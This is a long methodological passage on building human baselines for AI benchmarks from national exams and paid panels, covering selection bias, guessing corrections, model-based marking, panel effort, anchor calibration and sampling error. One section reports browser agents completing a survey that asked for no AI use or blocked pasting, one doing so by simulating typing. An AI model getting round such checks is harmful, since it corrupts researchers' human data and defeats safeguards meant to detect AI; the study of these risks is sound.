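Scoring only the shared items cannot fix the Polish comparison, because an average for a whole exam doesn't show how candidates did on its closed questions. Jassem and colleagues mainly use the human figures to see whether models and candidates do badly in the same years. A constant gap between the two wouldn't affect that analysis, but a change in the open questions would. The results vary widely. Mistral Large's scores correlated with candidates' scores at 0.93 on the junior high school exam, based on only five years, and at −0.29 on the high school exams.

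### Removing the items that people fail

Selecting items can also make people look more capable than they are. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) documents such a case in detail, although its questions don't come from national exams. The Google team wanted simple tasks on which a model's failure would be surprising, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

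Four people independently answered each of 315 candidate questions, and 80.3% of their 1,260 answers were correct. Kelly and colleagues then kept only the 251 questions that at least three of the four people had answered correctly. An audit for ambiguous wording, wrong answer keys and similar faults removed another 115. Human accuracy on the final 136 questions was 90.8%.

The published percentages let us separate the effects of the two steps. All four people solved 159 of the original questions, and exactly three people solved another 92. Before the audit, people had given 159 × 4 + 92 × 3 = 912 correct answers out of 1,004 on these 251 questions, or 90.8%. The whole rise came from dropping the 64 questions that fewer than three people solved, on which people had been right only 39% of the time. The audit left the figure unchanged.

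A reviewer attributed 244 of the 248 wrong answers to mistakes by the people answering and four to a problem with the question or its key. Removing hard questions was reasonable for a benchmark of tasks that people find easy. But the 90.8% applies only to questions chosen for high human accuracy, and the rule excluded any question with human accuracy below 75%.

Using the same answers to choose the questions and to calculate the human score adds another bias, because some questions pass the filter by luck. If 70% of people can solve a question, the chance that at least three of four people solve it is 0.7⁴ + 4 × 0.7³ × 0.3, or about 65%. Among groups with at least three correct answers, the average accuracy is 84%, which is 14 points above the true figure. Asking a new group of people to answer the retained questions would remove this bias.

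Kelly and colleagues also filtered questions by model performance, keeping a candidate question only if at least one of five leading models failed it at least once in four attempts. One filter raises human scores and the other lowers model scores, so the benchmark is a poor measure of the general gap between people and models. Kelly and colleagues therefore warn that when they compare people on the 315 questions with models on the 136, only the order of the categories is comparable.

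That order turned out to be reversed. People were least accurate on mathematical and rule-following tasks (76%) and most accurate on visual ones (84%). The models averaged 98% on the mathematical tasks and 83% on the visual ones. These were short everyday tasks, but the result suggests that when a builder removes the picture questions from an exam, as Jassem and colleagues did, the remaining questions may be the ones that suit models best.

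### Answer options and lucky guesses

People and models can face the same items in different forms. Of the 339 KCSAT-ML items with human rates, 203 were originally multiple-choice questions with five options, and the other 136 asked for a short answer. Park and colleagues converted the multiple-choice questions to short-answer items so that models couldn't score by guessing. The exam candidates had the options, and some who couldn't solve an item picked the right option by luck.

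The allowance for blind guessing used earlier for the MMLU workers is a standard correction with a general formula. Let *p* be the proportion correct, *k* the number of options and *s* the share of candidates who know the answer. Then

*p* = *s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*.

Solving for *s* gives

*s* = (*p* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*).

If 40% of candidates answered a five-option item correctly, the rate corrected for guessing, *s*, is (0.40 − 0.20)/0.80 = 25%. A model that solves such items 30% of the time without seeing the options scores 10 points below the published human rate but 5 points above the corrected one.

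Correcting an error rate for guessing multiplies it by *k*/(*k* − 1), which is 1.25 for five options. An error rate of 65% becomes 81%, enough to move an item from the middle group of KCSAT-ML to the hard one. Only 9 of the 78 items in the hard group were originally multiple-choice, probably in part because blind guessing alone would keep the error rate of a five-option item near or below 80%.

Park and colleagues recognise the mismatch and call the human rates a "difficulty proxy" for their version of the test. They argue that their analyses depend on the order of the difficulty groups rather than on exact rates. Results on the 136 items they didn't have to change support this argument. With reasoning switched on, the models' accuracy on those items fell from 85% on the easy ones to 59% on the hard ones, almost the same as the fall from 83% to 59% on the full set. However, one of their measures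 does depend on exact rates, because it counts the items on which a model makes more errors than the candidates. Lucky guesses make the candidates look better on this measure, so correcting for them would strengthen the finding that the best models outperform the candidates.

The correction is accurate only if candidates who don't know the answer guess at random. In practice, they can often rule out some of the options. Suppose 25% know the answer and all the others eliminate two of the five options before guessing. A third of those others will be right, which brings the proportion correct to 50%. The formula then gives 37.5% instead of the true 25%. An attractive wrong option can make the estimate too low. If only 12% of candidates answer correctly, the formula gives −10%, which is impossible. Many candidates must have been drawn to a wrong answer instead of choosing at random.

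Options can also help people who aren't guessing. A candidate who can't solve an equation may be able to try each of the five values in turn, and the formula can't account for this. It is therefore better to give the model the same options whenever the exam had them. Both scores then include luck, and the correction isn't needed to decide who did better, because it would widen the gap by a quarter without changing their order.

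Park and colleagues tested two models on the 203 original multiple-choice items, with and without the answer options. With its reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 scored about 20% with the options, which is the level of blind guessing, and less than 10% without them. Removing the options alone lowered its score by more than 10 points.

### Working time, pictures and extracted text

CSAT candidates have 100 minutes to work through the mathematics paper, so a model that must answer at once faces a different task. GPT-5.1's score on the 339 items dropped from 93.2% to 8.8% when reasoning was turned off and the model was told to give only the final answer. That is well below any average the candidates could have had. Park and colleagues also estimated whether each model could finish the paper within 100 minutes, but they call the estimate illustrative because speed depends on the hardware and the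 service that runs the model.

Candidates also read the questions from a printed page. KoNET's images of the questions come close to this, but in the main results Park and Kim added text that a separate program had extracted from them. The extra text helped some models far more than others. When the models reasoned step by step, it raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's overall score from 47.8 to 73.3 and GPT-4o's from 74.9 to 83.4, while the score of HyperCLOVA X, a Korean model, fell slightly from 75.2 to 74.0. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 40.2 when it had to answer immediately from the image alone, and 80.6 when it could reason and had the extracted text. For a comparison with humans, including the extracted text is reasonable if the question is whether a model knows the subject, but using the image alone is closer to what the candidates had to do.

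Extraction can also lose information. Jassem and colleagues took the text of the Polish exams from PDF files, many of which had no machine-readable text. Takami and colleagues retyped the Japanese exam pages, which combine speech balloons, maps and vertical writing, and saved the figures as separate files. To encourage the models to use the images, their default prompts left out the full text of the answer options, which the pupils could see.

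Takami and colleagues tested nine models with and without the pictures and found that the effect differed between subjects. On multiple-choice science items, average accuracy was 64.6% with the pictures and 53.5% without, so models often found the right answer without seeing them. In Japanese, average accuracy was slightly lower with the pictures (82.2%) than without (86.7%), though that result rests on only five items. A text-only version of an exam can therefore raise or lower a model's score, while the human baseline still comes from people who saw the whole page.

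Such differences matter less if readers know about them, but reports rarely describe in enough detail how people were tested. *HumanVQA* examined 49 benchmark reports with a human baseline and found that only one stated a time limit for the people and only one gave their screen resolution. *STREAM (ChemBio)* would require a report to state any differences between the AI evaluation and the human test, and what resources participants could use. Humanity's First Exam meets much of this standard. It reports that participants had no time limit and could use pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, but not a calculator, web search or language model, and that the models also had no external tools.

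### Who marks the answers

Benchmark builders increasingly use a language model to mark answers, which works well when the answer is a letter or a number. Park and colleagues used GPT-5 to mark KCSAT-ML, and its decisions matched those of fixed rules on 99.3% of 70,431 responses to items with whole-number answers. For KoNET, where most questions are multiple-choice, GPT-4o's marking matched the researchers' own in 97% to 98% of cases.

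Written explanations are much harder to mark. The Japanese benchmark has ten open items in science, ten in mathematics and four in Japanese. Two of its authors, one of them a former schoolteacher, marked the models' answers using the official conditions for a correct response. GPT-4o then marked the same answers. The human markers' figures below are averages of the two people's marks.

| Subject | Pupils | Model | Human markers | GPT-4o as marker |
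|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 57.7% | GPT-5 | 75% | 50% |
| Science | 57.7% | Claude Sonnet 4 | 60% | 50% |
| Mathematics | 53.1% | GPT-4o | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematics | 53.1% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Mathematics | 53.1% | Gemma 3 12B | 45% | 60% |

Takami and colleagues tested 11 models, and the choice of marker changed whether a model scored above or below the pupils' average for three of them in science and two in mathematics. GPT-5, for example, beat the pupils in science by 17 points when people marked its answers but trailed them by 8 when GPT-4o did. GPT-4o was usually the stricter marker, giving the 11 models an average of 46% in science where people gave them 56%. But Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 25 points higher in mathematics when GPT-4o did the marking. GPT-4o gave its own mathematics answers only 30%, so favouritism towards itself can't explain the pattern.

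The human markers' scores are the better match for the pupils' figures because both follow the official conditions. But human markers also disagree. The published agreement statistics imply that one marker accepted all ten of GPT-5's mathematics answers and the other only seven, so the reported 85% is the average of 100% and 70%. Takami and colleagues acknowledge that marks given by two of the benchmark's own authors are weaker evidence than marks from independent examiners would be.

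With ten items, one marker's decision on one answer moves the average of the two human markers by 5 points. GPT-4o's lead over the pupils in mathematics, 55% to 53.1%, is smaller than that, so it shows only that the two scores are close. GPT-5's 17-point lead in science amounts to fewer than two items. In Japanese, the pupils scored 71.2% and no model scored above 37.5% with either kind of marker, so the choice of marker does not change the result, although it rests on just four items.

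Takami and colleagues also scored the open answers automatically by character overlap, but these scores are not comparable to a proportion correct. The measure, called F1, combines the share of the model's characters that appear in the official answer with the share of the official answer's characters that the model produced. If the official answer is "12cm", then "13cm" shares three of its four characters and scores 0.75, although it is wrong. A correct explanation in different words may score much lower. In science, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.32 and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.38, but the human markers accepted 70% of Gemini's answers and 30% of GPT-4o-mini's. A model with an overlap score of 0.50 therefore did not necessarily do worse than the pupils, 57.7% of whom answered correctly.

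Researchers can check an automatic marker by giving it candidates' answers that official examiners have already marked. The Japanese dataset includes examples of correct and incorrect answers for this purpose or for training other markers. If GPT-4o rejected many answers that the examiners had accepted, researchers would need to adjust its scores for the models before comparing them with the pupils' scores.

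## Recruiting a panel to stand in for exam candidates

When nobody has released response rates for an exam, a benchmark builder can pay people to answer the items. Hendrycks and colleagues did this for MMLU with unspecialised workers on Mechanical Turk. For KoGEM, Kim and colleagues used Macromill Embrain, a Korean online research company, to recruit people who resembled each exam's candidates.

First-year university students, who had completed the relevant school curriculum within the past year, answered the items from the high-school equivalency exam (HSQE). Current civil servants, from their teens to their sixties, answered the items from the civil-service exams (CSE). Kim and colleagues wanted a wide range of ages to limit bias, and they kept the numbers of men and women as even as they could.

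The panel of 352 people answered 583 questions. Each person received at most 20, which helped them concentrate and kept any one person from affecting many questions. Each question got more than 10 answers, and their average became its human score. That many answers is enough for a rough rate per question, and each answer cost about $0.24.

Panels are popular partly because they are cheap. Ten answers to each of 583 questions make 5,830 answers, or about 17 from each of the 352 participants. If every participant had reached the limit of 20 questions, the total would have been 7,040. The whole panel therefore cost about $1,400 to $1,700.

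One sample question asks which of four sentences has parts that fit together. A wrong option, which translates as "I sang and danced at today's school festival", uses a single Korean verb for both activities, but that verb goes only with dancing. After choosing an option, the participant had to type a reason of at least 10 characters, or about three or four short Korean words.

Requiring panel members to type a reason for their answers makes it slower to click through the questions without reading them. It also brings their task closer to the models', because KoGEM prompted each model to choose an option and explain the choice in up to 100 characters. The published rates for the other two exams come from pupils who only had to choose an option.

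The participants' instructions also included criteria for "rejecting invalid responses as incorrect". This suggests that invalid answers counted as wrong rather than being excluded from the average, which lowers the proportion correct just as counting blanks as wrong does. The rule may discourage careless answers, but it gives them the same score as wrong answers from people who don't know the grammar.

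### How closely the panel resembles the candidates

A panel of civil servants differs from the candidates for a civil-service exam in two ways, one that raises its scores and one that lowers them. A competitive recruitment exam turns away most applicants, so the people who got the job probably scored above the average candidate at the time. But they have had little reason to keep studying since then, whereas candidates have prepared for months. An official in their fifties may have taken the exam decades ago, and office work rarely requires some of what it tests, such as the formal rules for writing Korean in Roman letters.

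The civil servants on the panel averaged between 43% and 55% on the four kinds of civil-service paper, where blind guessing would give 25%. People who pass a competitive exam presumably score higher than that when they sit it, so the panel's results suggest that forgetting, low effort or both outweighed the advantage of having been selected for the civil service.

Kim and colleagues describe one group of civil servants who answered both the 9th-grade exam and the harder 7th-grade exam. An official who entered the civil service at the 9th grade may never have passed the 7th-grade exam. On the other hand, past exams are public and candidates commonly practise on them, so some officials may have seen a question before.

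The equivalency exam has a different mismatch. Most of its candidates left school early, while the students in the panel finished school and won a university place. The students probably knew more grammar than the typical candidate, and they had studied it recently. They averaged 79%. The exam is fairly easy, so even weaker candidates solve many of the items, which limits how far the two groups' scores can differ.

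| Difference from real candidates | Civil servants on CSE items | Students on HSQE items |
|---|---|---|
| Selection before joining the panel | Raises the score | Raises the score |
| Time since they studied the subject | Lowers it, perhaps a lot for older officials | Little effect |
| Nothing depends on the result | Lowers it | Lowers it |
| Practice on the same exam's old papers | Less recent than the candidates' practice, so lowers it | Probably none, so lowers it |

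The students' score is therefore probably too high for HSQE candidates, unless low effort cancelled out their better education. The civil servants' score is probably too low for successful CSE candidates, but it could be too high or too low for CSE candidates as a whole, many of whom fail. Kim and colleagues measured none of these effects. The limitations they discuss are the benchmark's restriction to Korean, its focus on formal rules, the possibility that models had seen the questions in training, and the wording of prompts.

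The mismatch also makes the scores harder to interpret. People did better on the university-entrance exam and its mock exams than on the civil-service exams. Kim and colleagues connect this with the civil-service papers having more items on vocabulary and official norms, which people have to memorise. This explanation is plausible, but the gap could also arise because pupils preparing for exams answered the university-entrance questions, while officials who may not have studied grammar for years answered the civil-service ones.

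A benchmark builder could match the candidates more closely by recruiting people who are currently preparing for the civil-service exam. These recruits would have studied recently, as the candidates have, but they would not feel the pressure of the real exam. They would probably be harder to find than serving officials and cost more per answer.

### Effort when nothing is at stake

A panel member loses nothing by giving up on a hard question and can move on to the next paid answer sooner, whereas an exam candidate who gives up may lose a job or a university place. In *Measuring Success in Education*, Gneezy, List and colleagues (2017) tested how much incentives affect scores by paying some pupils for correct answers and comparing them with unpaid pupils.

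Researchers built a 25-minute mathematics test from 25 questions previously used in PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds. In 2016, 447 pupils at two American high schools and 280 pupils at three schools in Shanghai took it. American pupils in the paid group received an envelope containing 25 one-dollar bills and lost one dollar for each question they answered wrongly or left blank. The paid group in Shanghai received an amount with similar buying power. They announced the payment just before the test, so it could change how hard pupils tried but not how much they had studied.

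The payment raised American scores by 1.36 to 1.59 questions out of 25 (about 5 to 6 percentage points), depending on the method of analysis. In Shanghai, scores changed by about a quarter of a question, which could easily have been chance. Gneezy, List and colleagues (2019) reported the same contrast in the journal version of the study, which covers four Shanghai schools.

A gap of this size can decide whether a model appears to beat a panel. But a builder can't correct for it by adding 5 points to every panel's score, because the Shanghai pupils gained almost nothing. The experiment also tested schoolchildren in class, so it gives no direct estimate for Korean adults who signed up with a research company.

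Without payment, the American pupils answered most of the questions in the first half of the test and then left more and more blank. Payment raised the share of second-half questions they attempted by about 10 percentage points. It also raised accuracy on attempted questions by about 4 points, so the pupils were doing more than guessing. These results support KoGEM's limit of 20 questions per person. Giving each participant the questions in a different order would also help, because the same items wouldn't always come last.

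Payment most helped pupils who could solve the problems but hadn't been trying. Pupils with the lowest predicted scores attempted more questions when paid but hardly improved, probably because they didn't know the mathematics. For a grammar panel, this suggests that low effort matters more on items people could work out from their knowledge of the language than on items that require a rule they have forgotten.

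The effect also differed by sex, with American boys gaining 1.76 questions and girls 1.01. A panel with too many men might therefore understate human ability more than a balanced one would, which is a reason to balance the panel by gender, as Kim and colleagues tried to do.

The obvious remedy is to pay for correct answers, but the bonuses can cost more than the panel. If KoGEM's participants had answered 60% of 5,830 questions correctly and earned a dollar for each, the bonuses would have cost about $3,500, more than twice the basic cost. A smaller bonus might work, although the experiment didn't test one. A bonus also gives online participants more reason to look up the answers or ask a chatbot.

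### When panel members use AI

A human baseline is meaningless if a language model supplied the answers. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) looked for AI use among 250 people in the United States who completed a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They recruited the respondents from Mechanical Turk and Prolific, a platform that supplies paid participants mainly to academic researchers.

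The survey software recorded typing, copying and pasting. Xu and Malkin suspected participants of using AI if they copied at least 10 words from the survey and pasted in at least 10 words from elsewhere, if they pasted something for every open question, or if they admitted to using AI. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk of using AI for the basic version of the survey.

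These are estimates, because nobody knows which answers came from AI. The Mechanical Turk figure probably also includes careless or coordinated participants, since 41% of that group had closely related internet addresses. Even so, the difference between the platforms is too large to ignore. Participants in both groups had approval ratings above 98% from earlier work, so a high rating did not keep these problems out.

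AI use doesn't necessarily raise a panel's score. Xu and Malkin included a multiple-choice question to check whether participants had understood an explanation. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered it correctly when the researchers tested them on it, but only 67% of suspected AI users did, compared with 91% of other participants. The researchers think some people used AI for the open questions and clicked through the multiple-choice ones without much care.

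A panel that answers multiple-choice exam items and gives written reasons, as KoGEM's did, could have the same problem. Suppose honest participants would get 50% of four-option items right and a chatbot would get 90%. The table shows the panel's score if the suspected participants copy the chatbot's choices, and if they instead choose at random and use the chatbot only to write their reasons.

| Share of answers from suspected participants | They copy the chatbot's choices | They choose at random |
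|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 8% | 53% | 48% |
| 84% | 84% | 29% |

The error is 2 or 3 points at the Prolific rate, but at the Mechanical Turk rate the score gives almost no information about how people perform. The benchmark's builder wouldn't know whether it was too high or too low.

Participants who copy answers from a language model won't necessarily give the panel an unusual average. On each of the five exams that KoGEM's panel answered, GPT-4o scored within about six points of the panel. If some participants had copied from it, the human average would hardly have changed, so the scores can't show whether anyone did. A panel recruited today would have access to much stronger models, so copying would distort its average more.

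Researchers who collect free-text answers from online workers often report suspected AI use. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected such answers, 44 had seen some that they believed came from AI. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that less experienced researchers miss some cases. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

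Nearly all of the 44 had expected AI use before they collected their data, and about three quarters of those took precautions, most often by warning participants or adding attention checks. When they found suspect answers, 57% excluded them, but 14% kept some in the data without treating them differently. A human baseline built that way would include AI answers without warning the reader.

### Safeguards and what they cost

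Xu and Malkin tested several ways of preventing or detecting AI use. None of them is reliable enough to use alone.

| Safeguard | What happened | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask people not to use AI | Suspected use on Prolific fell from 8% to 0%, which may be chance | Nearly free, but depends on honesty |
| Ask afterwards whether they used it | 39% admitted it on Mechanical Turk and nobody did on Prolific | Nearly free, but people can lie |
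| Record copying and pasting | It identified most of the suspected users | Extra software and less privacy |
| Block copying and pasting | On Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% still appeared to use AI | 29% gave very poor answers |
| Remove people who finish too quickly | Suspected AI users tended to take longer than the others | Misses slow AI users |

The last row conflicts with common practice. Among the 44 researchers who had seen AI use, 64% named unusually fast completion as a sign of it. Velutharambath and colleagues defend checking for fast completion as a way to find people who made little effort, whatever the cause, which seems right. But in Xu and Malkin's survey, the typical suspected AI user took about ten minutes and the typical other participant about six. The difference was not statistically significant, but it doesn't support using speed to detect AI.

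Recording pastes is a less effective way to detect chatbot use on exam items than in surveys, because a participant can photograph the question with a phone and click the option the chatbot gives. Requiring a written reason gives the builder something to examine, but a participant can type 10 characters by hand in seconds. Asking for a longer reason would make pasting more tempting and easier to detect, but it would also take more of participants' time, which the builder would have to pay for.

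Removing suspicious answers may lower the human average by excluding the panel's best grammarians, whose reasons might be as polished and detailed as AI writing tends to be. Xu and Malkin's two human raters accepted 11 participants whom the copy-and-paste records had flagged and suspected six whom the records had not flagged. Reporting the human score both with and without the suspect answers is safer.

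Software can now also fill in a whole survey by itself. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin asked three browser agents, AI systems that operate a web browser for the user, to complete their survey 90 times each. Gemini's agent refused every time. When the survey asked participants not to use AI, Claude's agent refused all 30 times, while Perplexity's still completed it seven times. When the survey blocked pasting, Perplexity's agent failed every time, but Claude's completed it in 18 of 30 attempts by simulating typing.

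When asked which AI had helped, the two agents correctly named themselves in 59 of the 63 surveys they completed. A question about AI use is therefore worth including, though newer agents may behave differently and a user can tell an agent to lie.

Supervision gives stronger protection. *HumanVQA* combined an online panel of 100 with 20 people who did the same tasks in person, on a calibrated monitor with a chin rest. Exam benchmark builders could test a small group in a room without phones and compare its score with the online panel's. If the online panel does much better on the same items, AI use is one possible reason. Supervising all 352 of KoGEM's participants would have required rooms, staff and travel, and would probably have cost many times the original $0.24 per answer. Xu and Malkin suggest screen recordings as a last resort, and say platforms could offer locked-down browsers like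 those some universities use for exams. Neither measure would stop participants from using a phone.

### What builders report about their panels

Readers can judge these risks only if the builder describes the panel. *HumanVQA* audited 101 benchmarks. Of the 49 that had a human baseline, 28 gave a human score without the number of people it was based on. These benchmarks consist of questions about images and mostly don't come from exams, but their builders face the same recruitment decisions.

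A surprising human score is impossible to explain when details of how people were tested are missing. The published human accuracy on V\*, a benchmark that asks about small details in large pictures, is 98.95%. Participants in *HumanVQA* averaged 60.6% on a sample of its questions, even though they could see the question first, take as long as they liked and choose between only two options. On another benchmark, Winoground, the published and new scores were just two points apart. The small details in V\* may have been unreadable on the *HumanVQA* participants' screens, and perhaps the original participants could enlarge the pictures.

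*HumanVQA* recommends reporting how many people answered each item, how much they agreed, and the test conditions. KoGEM's description is better than most by this standard, since it gives the number of participants, their backgrounds, the recruiting company, the workload and the cost. However, it does not compare the participants with real candidates, which would show whether the chosen groups were suitable.

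Some builders decide that no panel would be suitable. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of AI agents that build financial spreadsheets, has no human baseline. Its builders argue that a human pass rate would depend on how experienced the people were, how long they had and whether someone reviewed their work, and that there is no standard for any of these. They instead estimate how long each task would take a person and what expertise it needs. This avoids a misleading human score, but it means they cannot claim that an agent outperforms people. *STREAM (ChemBio)* allows a report to omit a human baseline if it explains why the comparison would be inappropriate or infeasible and offers another point of reference.

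National exams come with standard time limits and a well-defined group of candidates, but the builder of a human baseline lacks a way to connect the panel to those candidates.

### Calibrating a panel with anchor items

Anchor items are questions that both the panel and real candidates have answered. Comparing the two groups' results on these questions shows how much stronger or weaker the panel is. The benchmark's builder can then adjust the panel's results on the remaining questions.

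The adjustment works better with odds than with percentages. The odds of a correct answer are the proportion correct divided by the proportion wrong, so 80% correct gives odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4. Suppose a panel answers three anchor items for which the exam body has released candidates' results.

| Anchor item | Candidates correct | Candidates' odds | Panel correct | Panel's odds | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
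| A | 80% | 4 | 67% | 2 | 2 |
| B | 60% | 1.5 | 43% | 0.75 | 2 |
| C | 50% | 1 | 33% | 0.5 | 2 |

The candidates' odds of solving each item are twice the panel's. If 50% of the panel solve a new item, the panel's odds are 1 and the candidates' are 2, so an estimated 67% of candidates would solve it. If 90% of the panel solve another item, the panel's odds are 9 and the candidates' are 18, which gives an estimate of about 95%.

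On the anchors, the panel scores an average of about 16 percentage points below the candidates. Adding that gap to the panel's 90% on the second item would give an impossible estimate of 106% for the candidates. An estimate calculated from odds cannot exceed 100%.

Real data won't give the same ratio for every item, so the builder has to combine many anchors. The result is reliable only if the panel's disadvantage is similar on the anchors and the other items. This could easily be false for civil servants, who write official documents at work and may remember spelling rules much better than the technical terms for sound changes. If all the anchors tested sound changes, the adjustment would make the estimates for spelling too high. The anchors should therefore cover the same topics and range of difficulty as the rest of the benchmark.

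Participants also shouldn't know which items are anchors, and the anchors should be spread through the session. If they all came first, when people were fresh, they would overstate the panel's ability on the remaining questions. Answers to published exam questions are also easy to find online, and someone who looked up the anchors but not the other items would distort the adjustment.

Gneezy and colleagues used the same principle to put their pupils on the PISA scale. PISA publishes individual pupils' answers, so the researchers could match each pupil in their experiment to earlier pupils with the same pattern of right and wrong answers, and assign the average PISA score of those earlier pupils. Five of the questions came from the 2000 assessment, for example, so there were 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns for that year. The researchers then combined the estimates from the three assessments that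 had supplied their questions.

Two schools don't represent the United States, so the researchers then weighted the sample. They divided the estimated scores into bands, weighted the unpaid pupils so that each band had its national share, and applied the same weights to the paid group. The payment raised scores by 22 points on the PISA scale before weighting and 24 after it, enough to move the United States from 36th to about 19th place in mathematics in 2012. In this case the make-up of the sample made little difference to the size of the effect, but the researchers could find that out only because they had anchor items.

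KoGEM could have used a simpler version without individual records. It already had Megastudy's response rates for hundreds of mock-exam items. If each of the 352 participants had answered five of those items, the extra 1,760 answers would have cost about $420. The results would have shown how the civil servants and students compared with the pupils who use Megastudy.

Such anchors could help estimate how Megastudy's pupils would have done on the civil-service items, which would give the whole benchmark one reference population. They couldn't show how civil-service candidates would have done, because those candidates hadn't answered the mock-exam items. To calibrate the panel to civil-service candidates, the builders would need results from at least a small group of them on some of the same questions.

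Spreading the 1,760 answers over 20 anchor items would give 88 answers per item. KoGEM collected only about 10 answers for an ordinary item, and with so few, chance would make the ratio for any single anchor nearly useless. For instance, if the panel's true accuracy were 50%, getting four answers out of 10 right instead of six would more than double the estimated ratio.

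## How many people must answer each question

Ten answers are far too few to estimate how hard one question is. But ten answers to each of several hundred questions can give a good average, because the errors on individual questions partly cancel out. A good average is enough for a single human baseline. A benchmark builder who also wants to pick anchor items or sort questions into easy and hard groups needs a good estimate for every question, which takes more than ten answers each.

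### The difficulty of one item

If a share *p* of a population can solve an item and *n* randomly chosen people answer it, the standard error of the proportion correct is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The error is largest when half the population can solve the item.

| Answers to the item | Standard error when *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 16 percentage points |
| 100 | 5 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points |

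KoGEM's panel rates fall in the first row of this table and its published rates in the last.

Suppose six of 10 people solve an item. The simplest 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of 60%, from 30% to 90%. This method is unreliable in small samples. If nine of 10 people solve the item, the upper limit is 109%.

The Wilson interval avoids this problem. It contains every true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from that true rate. For six correct answers out of 10, it runs from about 31% to 83%. At a true rate of 31%, the standard error is 14.6 points, so the observed 60% is about 1.96 standard errors away. For nine out of 10, the interval is 60% to 98%.

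Ten answers per item are often too few to rank two items by difficulty. If 60% of people can solve one item and 40% can solve another, samples of 10 will fail to show the first as easier about a quarter of the time. For an item of medium difficulty, estimating the share of people who can solve it to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 96 people.

### The average over many items

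KoGEM's panel gave at most 7,040 answers, or about 12 per item, so each item's score has a standard error of roughly 14 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the average over 583 items has a standard error of 14/√583, or about 0.6 points. The formula for a single proportion gives the same result with *n* = 7,040.

This figure is too optimistic because the answers aren't independent. Someone who knows grammar well will get most of their 20 questions right, so if the panel happens to include too many such people, they raise the average on many questions at once.

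Let *m* be the number of answers per person and *r* the correlation between two answers from the same person. If a single answer has variance *v*, the sum of *m* independent answers has variance *mv*. Correlation adds *rv* for each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of answers, so the total is *mv* × (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*). The factor by which the variance grows is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*.

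With 20 answers per person and *r* = 0.1, the design effect is 2.9. The standard error grows by a factor of √2.9, or about 1.7, from 0.6 points to 1.0. The 7,040 answers give about as much precision as 2,400 independent ones. This does not affect the estimate for a single item, since each person answers it only once.

The assumed value of 0.1 means that people's underlying accuracy varies with a standard deviation of about 16 points, which is plausible for a group as mixed as KoGEM's civil servants. Other panels may be much more uniform. *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice* (Brglez and Vintar, 2025) tested 57 volunteers on SloPragEval, a benchmark of implied meaning in Slovene, giving each person 50 randomly selected items. Their scores averaged 84%, with a standard deviation of 6 points.

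If all 57 had been equally able, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 5.2 points. The observed variance is about 1.3 times (6²/5.2²) what luck would produce, which puts *r* near 0.01. At that value, the standard error for KoGEM's panel would be only about 0.65 points.

A builder who has each person's score doesn't need to assume a value for *r*. If everyone answers a similar random mix of items, the standard error of the average is the standard deviation of the individual scores divided by the square root of the number of people. For the Slovene volunteers, that is 6/√57, or 0.8 points.

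### The items are a sample too

On KoGEM's 7th-grade exam for local officials, Kim and colleagues report 51.00% for GPT-4o and 48.07% for the panel. Every model's score on this exam is a whole percentage, so the exam almost certainly contributes 100 items to the benchmark. A score of 51% on 100 items has a standard error of about 5 points, and adding people to the panel wouldn't reduce it.

Whether those 5 points matter depends on the claim. Kim and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to zero or close to it for most models, including GPT-4o, so a second run on the same questions would give almost the same score. The choice of questions adds no uncertainty to the claim that GPT-4o solved 51 of these 100 questions. It does add uncertainty to the broader claim that GPT-4o is better at Korean grammar than civil servants are, because examiners could have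 set other questions. On another 100, GPT-4o might easily have scored 46% or 56%.

The number of items limits precision even for KoGEM as a whole. The panel supplied the human figures for about 39% of the items, so a 1.0-point error in the panel's average would shift the overall human average by only 0.4 points. GPT-4o's overall score, 57.87% on 1,524 items, has a standard error of about 1.3 points.

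Questions can also be related to one another, as answers from the same person are. A candidate or model that misreads a passage may miss every question about it, so 100 questions on 50 passages provide less information than 100 unrelated questions. The 673 questions in *HEART-Bench* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ask which decision a fictional character would make, and many share one of 64 scenarios. When comparing models, the paper therefore calculates intervals by treating each scenario and its questions as a single unit.

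### Comparing people and models item by item

A hard set of questions lowers both the human and model scores, so the gap between them is often less uncertain than one would estimate by combining their separate standard errors. To account for this, a researcher subtracts the human proportion correct from the model's result (1 or 0) on each question, then averages the differences.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 items and the human rates are known exactly.

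| Items | People correct | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easy items | 80% | 45 | 5 |
| 50 hard items | 20% | 10 | 40 |

The model scores 55% and people average 50%. If the two scores came from separate sets of similar items, the 5-point gap would have a standard error of 5.8 points. When both answer the same items, we can subtract the human average from the model's score on each one. The difference is +0.2 when the model solves an easy item, −0.8 when it misses one, +0.8 when it solves a hard item and −0.2 when it misses one. These differences have a standard deviation of about 0.36, so their average has a standard error of 3.6 points. Using the same items reduces the error only because the model and people find the same items hard.

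*StateSight* (Lin, 2026) shows the benefit of comparing models on the same questions. GPT-5.5 solved 59.3% of 300 questions about folding a flat pattern into a cube, and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 53.3%. Their separate Wilson intervals, 53.7% to 64.7% and 47.7% to 58.9%, overlap. Treating the scores as independent gives an interval of roughly −2 to 14 points for the gap, which includes zero. Lin instead resampled the questions and compared the models on the same ones each time, which gave an interval of 0.7 to 11.3 points.

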